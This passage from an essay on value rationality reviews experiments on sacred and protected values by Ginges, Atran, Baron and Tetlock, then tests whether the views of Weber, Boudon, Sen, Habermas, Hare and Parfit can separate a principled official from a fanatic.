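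A fixed price on the value could not produce this reversal. A wide theorist could attribute it to the insult of being offered money, and the researchers had predicted it on similar grounds, arguing that people follow a rule against measuring sacred things on a material scale. But absolutists also became more hostile in another experiment that offered no cash, where the sweetener was that Israelis would live in peace and prosperity, free of the threat of war or terrorism.

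With the symbolic deal, the odds that absolutist students would express intense anger and disgust fell by about half, as did the odds that refugees would say they felt joy on hearing of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of strong support for violence fell by three quarters. People didn't think the symbolic deals were any more likely to work, so a better prospect of peace can't explain the change.

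Absolutists therefore do care about some of what is offered. Ginges and colleagues had expected this, since they do not think sacred values have infinite worth. But the experiment measured anger and support for violence, and a settler who is less angry about a deal may still reject it. The results also don't quite match the official's case. If she considers the size of an offer irrelevant, she should be as calm about fifty million as about fifty, but the absolutists became more hostile when the offer improved. She could keep refusing while growing more indignant as offers rise, so an investigator would have to measure refusal and indignation separately.

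The deals in these experiments were hypothetical, so participants risked no money by sounding uncompromising. People in a real conflict may also call an issue non-negotiable as a bargaining position. But bargainers should have welcomed a better offer, at least privately, and it is hard to see why bluffing would make them react in the opposite way from their neighbours.

Later studies point in the same direction. In an essay for the Library of Social Science (2018), the anthropologist Scott Atran, who worked on the 2007 experiments, writes that material offers can also backfire among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. *Sacred barriers to conflict resolution* (Atran, Axelrod and Davis, 2007) draws out the lesson for negotiators. *Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod) compares the answers of ordinary people with those of their leaders and looks for ways to redescribe sacred values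 so that the two sides can settle. In a review of this research, Ginges and Atran conclude that people may act on "principles rather than prospects" when the two conflict. Atran or Ginges took part in all of this work, so it doesn't show that several independent groups have found the effect.

### Absolute values that bend

Experiments with American students, published by Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner in 2000, suggest that many people who call a value absolute don't mean it. Baron and Leshner studied "protected values", which people say they would not trade for anything, such as a refusal to let a species die out. When they asked people to think of cases where the benefits might be great enough to justify a trade, many stopped calling the value absolute. People were also willing to act against such a value if the harm was small or improbable enough.

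Someone who stops claiming that her value is unconditional after thinking of a counterexample had overstated it, and a survey question would have misclassified her. But someone who accepts a tiny risk of doing harm has shown only that her preference isn't lexicographic. She may still refuse every offer to do the harm knowingly.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied what he called taboo trade-offs, in which people weigh something sacred against something ordinary such as money. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital director deciding whether to pay for an operation to save a child's life or spend the money on other things. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, which Tetlock called a tragic trade-off, they thought better of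 him for taking a long time.

This supports the idea that merely considering some offers is a failure, as it would be for a friend who asked for an hour to think about selling a friendship. But the participants were judging someone else, a hospital director, and gave up nothing by doing so. Tetlock also found that people accept a trade-off more easily when its description hides the sale or presents it as a choice between two sacred things. He concluded that many sacred values are only "pseudosacred". On this view, the developer should stop mentioning money and tell the official that families will go without homes unless she signs.

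Ginges and colleagues replied that these experiments used students and unrealistic stories, whereas they had asked people about issues central to their lives. This is a fair point, but Baron and Leshner's finding could still apply, because nobody asked the settlers or refugees to think of counterexamples. Some of the refugees who ruled out any trade might have thought of one. But if the absolutists had been ordinary opponents of compromise who exaggerated, the randomly assigned sweetener should have softened them as it softened the others. As a group, they seem to reason differently, even if some of them would give way under other conditions.

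### What indifference to cost shows

People may ignore the drawbacks of an action out of habit, as well as because of an unconditional value or a very strong conditional one. A habitual voter and a value-rational voter will both vote in the rain, so turning out in bad weather doesn't show which motive a person has. Studies that try to separate habit from character estimate that having voted once raises the probability of voting again by between 13% and 47%.

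This is a particular problem for the model of frame selection, because its automatic voter doesn't notice that there is anything to decide and so isn't value-rational in Weber's sense. The Canadian experiment comes closest of the voting studies to separating habit from conviction, since it made students think about the drawbacks of voting and then observed who still voted. The students heard in the presentation that their own vote was unlikely to change the result, much as the developer tells the official that her colleague will sign the papers anyway.

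Together, the experiments make it hard to maintain that everyone who appeals to a principle is quietly weighing it against her interests. They reasonably support the explanatory claim that values held as binding motivate some people in a way that prices don't. They don't show how many such people there are, or that any of them would refuse an offer as large as the developer's.

None of this bears on whether those people act rationally in the evaluative sense. Ginges and colleagues described the reaction to the sweetened deals as irrational because an added benefit should make a deal provoke less anger. That follows only if the absolutists ought to count the money in the deal's favour, which is what they and the economist disagree about. But the absolutists' steadiness is no evidence that they are right. An investigator could find that a rescuer cared as little about danger as a supporter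 of violence cared about peace and prosperity, and would still have to examine their reasons to judge whether either had good enough ones.

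## The objection that any fanatic would count as rational

The official who refuses permits to every member of a religion he despises thinks he is doing his duty, and nobody can buy him off either. If the official who refuses the bribe is rational because she holds her value at any price, he seems to be rational too. A critic can turn this into an argument against the whole idea of value rationality:

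1. On the wider concept of rationality, a person is rational if she sincerely holds an unconditional value and acts on it.
2. Fanatics and dutiful persecutors sincerely hold unconditional values and act on them.
3. So, on the wider concept, they are rational.
4. A term of praise that covers fanatics and dutiful persecutors excludes nobody.
5. So we should drop the wider concept.

This objection differs from Opp's, which was that reasons found afterwards explain nothing. The critic can accept that the persecutor's conviction fully explains his refusals, and that an investigator who had measured it years earlier could have predicted every one. The critic objects to calling the persecutor "rational" because the word commends him as it does the official.

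The fourth step is an exaggeration, because the many people who drop their principles as soon as they become awkward don't count as rational in this sense. But the objection needs only the weaker claim that "rational" isn't much use as praise if it can't separate the official from the persecutor. A defender can reply that Weber never meant "rational" as praise, or that a rational person has to meet some further condition, which the persecutor fails.

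### What Lukes and Elster objected to

The social theorist Steven Lukes gives the critic less support than he appears to, because his complaint was about Weber's use of "rational" in general. In *Some problems about rationality*, Lukes (1967) wrote that the word had caused "untold confusion and obscurity" among sociological theorists. In a footnote he held Weber largely responsible, and called his use of such terms "irredeemably opaque and shifting". Boudon cited these pages in his 1997 essay on value rationality, but Lukes does not mention value rationality there.

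Lukes went on to list senses in which people call actions rational. The agent may be pursuing a goal. She may be taking the most efficient means to it, or the means she believes is most efficient. Her action may serve her long-term ends, whether or not she knows it. Or her ends may be the ones she ought to have. Only the last sense implies approval of the agent's ends. The critic's argument shifts between these senses. Its first step is plausible if "rational" means something like purposeful and clear-headed, but its fourth step uses the word to praise the agent's ends.

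Elster classes value-rational behaviour as irrational, but only in a parenthesis. In the conclusion to his essay, he says that he learned more from Weber's analysis of irrational behaviour, "including value-rational behavior", than from Weber's analysis of instrumental rationality. He gives no argument for the classification, and none follows from his own model of rational action, which sets no limits on what people may want. He thought emotions can make behaviour irrational by distorting people's beliefs, but he does not say that value-rational people's beliefs are distorted in this way.

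Perhaps the critic had in mind that Weber's value-rational agent disregards her prospects of success, while the model treats actions as means. But that applies equally to the official and the persecutor. If the critic is right that calling both rational blurs an important difference, calling both irrational blurs it just as much.

### Three people who will not give way

We can test whether a further condition could separate them by trying each proposal on three people. The first is the official who refuses the bribe, and the second is the feuding brother who thinks he must avenge his sister whatever the consequences for him. The third comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare, who hoped to show that nobody could seriously defend persecution as a moral duty without accepting it for himself.

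According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he thought that two features of the word "ought" made this possible. Whoever says that he ought to do something must accept the same for anyone in a relevantly similar situation, and whoever sincerely accepts an "ought" wants people to act on it. Hare applied this to three men, A, B and C, where A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors:

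1. B says, "I ought to put A in prison."
2. He must then accept that any creditor ought to imprison his debtor when there is no other way to get the money.
3. So he must accept "Let C put me in prison."
4. He doesn't want C to do that, so he can't sincerely say what he said at the start.

Hare thought the argument would still work if B owed nothing, because B would have to accept prison for himself in the imagined case where he was in A's position.

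The argument fails against someone who is willing to go to prison. In the chapter *Toleration and Fanaticism* of *Freedom and Reason*, Hare (1963) proposed showing a Nazi who wants to exterminate the Jews convincing evidence that his own parents were Jews, to see whether he would tell the authorities to send him and his family to a camp. Hare would then tell him that the evidence was forged and ask whether he still thinks as he did. He expected most Nazis to give way. But a true fanatic would say that if he were a Jew, he too should die, and Hare admitted that he had no argument against such a person.

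*Ideas Endangering Peace*, a newspaper report of a lecture Hare gave in New Zealand in 1966, describes how he distinguished fanatics from nationalists. According to the report, he said that nationalists disregard the interests of other countries, often by treating trivial differences between nations as important, whereas fanatics pursue an ideal "at the expense of all other interests, even" their own. This makes the fanatic uncomfortably similar to the official, since neither asks for an exception or will be bought off. The obvious difference is that the official gives up only her own interests, since the building goes up anyway, while the fanatic sacrifices other people.

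### Clear and consistent values

The official has both of Weber's marks of a value-rational person, because he has consciously formulated his value and plans consistently. The avenger has them too if he could state his duty and would still act on it after his anger had cooled. He lacks them if he is only lashing out in anger, or if he is trying to escape the shame of his neighbours' disapproval, as Elster thought often happens with social norms.

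Hare's fanatic meets Weber's two criteria best of all, because he is consistent enough to die for his principle. A persecuting official who quietly grants a permit to a golfing partner from the despised religion fails them, as does a Nazi who discovers that he has a Jewish grandmother and decides that she doesn't count. The criteria therefore exclude the half-hearted persecutor but admit the thorough one. This would be absurd if "rational" were a compliment, but it makes sense if Weber wanted to know whose conduct an observer could understand by working out what a value requires.

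In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, Paul Katsafanas (2019) explains that consistency is a poor defence against fanaticism because fanatics usually reason well about everything except the ideal itself. The Islamic State published answers to questions about whom its fighters were allowed to enslave, and he observes that these answers, however grotesque, follow from the premises its members accept. Further training in logic would probably have led them to apply those premises more thoroughly.

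### Reasons that other people could accept

Some readers of Weber take value rationality to be conformity to one's own values, which would make any fanatic rational. Boudon objected that Weber wrote of rationality, not conformity, and ranked value rationality equally with instrumental rationality. Boudon's own test was whether people have strong reasons, which they expect others to share.

The condition that others would accept an agent's reasons can mean that she thinks they would, or that they really would. Fanatics easily meet the condition in the first sense. Katsafanas notes that a fanatic knows other people reject his ideal but thinks they are profoundly mistaken. Hare's Nazi may be sure that anybody who understood history as he does would agree with him.

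If others must actually accept the reasons, it matters who they are. The avenger's family accept his, and the culprit's family may accept them too, since they would do the same. Lukes allowed for this by distinguishing two kinds of criteria of rationality. Some belong to a particular society, and its members can use them to judge whether a person's reasons, and even his ends, are adequate. Others, chiefly truth and logic, hold everywhere, because outsiders could not learn the language of people who lacked them. The avenger does well by his society's standards. Truth and logic don't settle whether he has a duty of revenge, though they count against him if he has tracked down the wrong man.

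But if one's reasons need only be accepted by people who share one's code, every established code counts as rational, including a Nazi party's. Lukes quotes a similar complaint from the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner about colleagues who always found a sensible reading of the strange beliefs they studied. Gellner thought their method guaranteed that they would never find a belief absurd.

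Boudon's appeal to the impartial spectator, who has no stake in the matter, is an improvement. Uninvolved people would mostly reject the fanatic's reasons, accept the official's and divide over the avenger's. But people with no stake can still share a prejudice. In a town where nearly everybody despises a religion, few uninvolved people would object to the persecuting official. To exclude him, Boudon has to say that a spectator who shares the prejudice isn't impartial, which requires a standard that doesn't depend on what people accept.

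### Values that survive scrutiny

Sen thought that rational people base their choices on reasoning they "can reflectively sustain" when they examine it critically, as Manzo quotes from *The Idea of Justice*. Sen added that they should also be able to defend their reasoning to others. The first requirement works well against fanatics as philosophers have traditionally described them. According to Katsafanas, Enlightenment thinkers such as John Locke and Kant thought that fanatics were unwaveringly committed to an ideal, refused to examine it rationally, and believed that something other than reason authorised it.

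He gives the example of Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer who in the 1870s killed his sleeping daughter because he believed that God was testing him as He had tested Abraham. Freeman told his neighbours that she would rise on the third day. When she didn't, he was untroubled and said that nobody knew how long a "day" was in scripture. Lukes counts beliefs as irrational when people protect them by explaining away whatever counts against them, and Freeman could sustain his reasoning only by doing this.

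Hare's fanatic is harder to exclude. Suppose he learns that everything he believed about Jewish conspiracies and racial biology is false, and replies that he wants a nation without Jews all the same. He no longer relies on any evidence, so scrutinizing the evidence can't change his mind. He can sustain his reasoning on his own indefinitely, but he can't defend it to his victims. He therefore fails only Sen's second requirement, whereas Freeman fails the first.

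Scrutiny might or might not change the avenger's mind. He may believe that enemies will attack any family that leaves an insult unavenged. Elster describes a "belief trap", an idea he takes from the political scientist Gerry Mackie, in which people can't correct a false belief because they think testing it would be too risky. The avenger could test his belief only by risking his family, so he has good reason to keep it. He might give up the belief if he met families who had stopped feuding and lived in peace.

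The official's principle would probably survive scrutiny, though perhaps in a different form. If she imagined the developer offering the money to a hospital, she might conclude that she should never sell a decision for her own gain but that some other exchanges were open to argument. Many of the students who called their values absolute did something similar when Baron and Leshner asked them for counterexamples. So scrutiny that makes people more rational in Sen's sense may leave them with fewer unconditional values.

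### Defending a claim to the people it affects

In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that someone who states a fact claims that it is true, while someone who follows a norm claims that it is right. A rational person can defend such claims with reasons when others criticise them. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he added that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could freely accept the results of people generally following it, and would prefer them to the results of the known alternatives.

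Whether someone argues rationally is a separate question from whether everyone affected could accept his norm. A Nazi who listens patiently to objections and answers them argues rationally, while one who shouts his critics down doesn't. But the norm they share fails either way, because the people who would be killed under it could not accept it. It doesn't help the fanatic to say that he would accept it in their place, because Habermas wanted the people affected to speak for themselves, whereas Hare let each person imagine himself in every position.

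Even developers could accept the official's rule against selling planning decisions, because a richer rival might outbid them. It is less certain that everyone would want the rule to hold when the money would go to a hospital, because patients might reasonably ask for an exception.

Whether people would accept a duty of revenge depends on the alternatives. People who know of working courts would hardly prefer a feud in which both families lose sons. Where nobody can enforce a judgment, fear of revenge may be the only protection anyone has, and both families might accept the duty. But they would accept it because it prevents violence, whereas the avenger thinks he must act even if his revenge prevents nothing.

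Habermas's second test excludes the fanatic more firmly than Boudon's or Sen's, because it gives the victims a say. But the fanatic can ask why ignoring them would be irrational. Habermas answered that anyone who argues at all already accepts certain rules, for example that nobody may silence an objector by force. This may be a problem for a fanatic who wants to convince people, but not for one who only wants to win. Habermas's principle seems to show that the fanatic's norm is wrong, but it takes a further argument to show that people who follow wrong norms are irrational, since they can do so without being confused or careless.

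### Ends that are irrational in themselves

The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a person's ends can be irrational even if he has thought them through and holds no false beliefs. He imagined a man who cares about pain as much as anybody else, except when it will come on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows that Tuesdays are ordinary days and that the agony will be just as bad when it comes. Hume's view implies that nothing is wrong with this preference. Parfit thought it plainly irrational, because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to mind it less.

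The official's end isn't arbitrary in this way, because whether an official sold a decision matters to the people it affects, and the colour of the envelope doesn't. The avenger's end also rests on a difference many people consider important, between the wrongdoer and everybody else. In some feuds, though, any man in the culprit's family will do as a victim, and it is much harder to see why a cousin who had no part in the insult should die for it.

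Parfit's view makes it hard for Hare's fanatic to defend his end. If the fanatic says that Jews must die because they are plotting against the nation, we can examine his evidence and refute him, and Elster points out that behaviour can't be more rational than the beliefs behind it. If he gives up these beliefs and says that Jewish ancestry is enough by itself, his end looks as arbitrary as indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, and does far more harm.

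A persecutor with religious reasons can avoid both problems. He doesn't consider the difference between believers and heretics arbitrary, because he thinks God has commanded him to treat them differently. Evidence can't easily refute him either. Lukes conceded that the universal test of truth is of limited use for religious beliefs, which experience can't directly confirm or disprove. In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit held that people act rationally when the truth of their beliefs would give them sufficient reason for what they do. If God's command would be a sufficient reason, the persecutor may be acting rationally in this sense. A critic has to ask whether his belief is reasonable, or whether even a god could make such an order right.

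Critics of Parfit can also say that he has only expressed his own view of which differences matter. This is a fair point against anyone who hoped to convert a fanatic by logic. But a critic who fully accepts Hume's view must say that a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays is perfectly rational, and few people will find that easier to believe than Parfit's view.

### Why form alone does not stop the fanatic

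| Test | Official | Avenger | Hare's fanatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear formulation and consistent planning (Weber) | Passes | Passes if he acts from duty, not anger | Passes |
| Reasons others could accept (Boudon) | Passes | Passes among people who share his code | Passes in his own eyes, but not before impartial people |
| Reasoning that survives scrutiny (Sen) | Passes, perhaps with exceptions | Passes unless he learns that families can safely stop feuding | Can sustain it alone, but can't defend it to his victims |
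| A norm that everyone affected could accept (Habermas) | Passes | Fails where people know of working courts | Fails |
| An end that isn't arbitrary (Parfit) | Passes | Passes against the culprit, but hardly against a cousin | Fails, unless he believes the victims are dangerous |

The fanatic passes Weber's test because it depends only on how a person holds a value. He would fail a test based on what the value is or how it affects other people.

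Hare spent years trying to exclude the fanatic by the logic of "ought" alone. He set out the resulting argument fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it. When I imagine being another person, he argued, I must give that person's preferences the weight they would have if they were mine. A Nazi who imagines being his victim must therefore take on the victim's wish to live. The Nazi's ideal is then one preference among many, and if he lets it override other people's stronger preferences, he is a kind of egoist.

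Many philosophers doubted that the meaning of "ought" could commit anyone to so much. Hare himself accepted that people can escape the argument by making no moral judgements at all. The repair also creates a problem for the official, because her principle becomes one more preference to weigh. If the developer's building needed her signature and hundreds of families badly wanted the flats, their wishes might outweigh both hers and everybody's wish for honest planners. Hare could still advise officials never to calculate about bribes, since people who do so tend to favour themselves. But she would then be following the rule because it gives good results, and would no longer hold the value unconditionally.

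### The efficient murderer

A defender of value rationality can also reply that the critic's argument would equally rule out instrumental rationality. A murderer who studies poisons, chooses the surest one and establishes an alibi is instrumentally rational, however wicked his end. Nobody proposes to abandon the concept of instrumental rationality for that reason, so the fact that persecutors can be value-rational is no reason to abandon value rationality.

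This reply is enough to defend Weber. He used "rational" to make conduct intelligible, and historians want to explain what wicked people do too, so the concept has to apply to them. Instrumental and value rationality both still exclude plenty of conduct. A man who tries to kill his enemy by sticking a pin through a doll isn't instrumentally rational by Elster's standards, and a persecutor who makes exceptions for his friends isn't value-rational by Weber's.

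The two concepts are not quite equal, though, because an observer can usually find out whether a poison works without sharing the murderer's aims, whereas Weber's test can only reveal a fanatic's inconsistency or lack of clarity. The reply also does little for Boudon. Instrumentalists never offered to evaluate the murderer's ends, but Boudon held that people can have better or worse reasons for their values. He therefore needs to explain what is wrong with the persecutor's reasons, even though instrumentalists don't.

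Much of the critic's argument loses its force if we don't take "rational" to mean "right". An official who turned down the bribe because her horoscope told her to would do the right thing irrationally. The avenger may be rational by the standards of his society and still do wrong. Refusing every compromise doesn't show that somebody is wrong, either. Katsafanas recalls that the American senator John C. Calhoun accused abolitionists of fanaticism in 1836, and that the British campaigner William Wilberforce had already answered such a charge by saying that if feeling for other people's suffering made him a fanatic, he was an incurable one. The philosopher Quassim Cassam (2021) discusses the political theorist Joel Olson's defence of the followers of the American abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison. Olson regarded their zealotry as "a strategy rather than a temperament", and as the only effective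 way to end slavery.

Garrison was probably as immovable as Hare's Nazi, so we can't tell them apart by how firmly they held their views. Habermas's principle seems to separate them, because enslaved people could accept abolition and Jews could not accept their own extermination. But abolition also affected slaveholders, many of whom would have rejected it. We can say they *could* have accepted it only by setting aside their interest in owning other people, and we set that aside because we already think nobody is entitled to own anyone.
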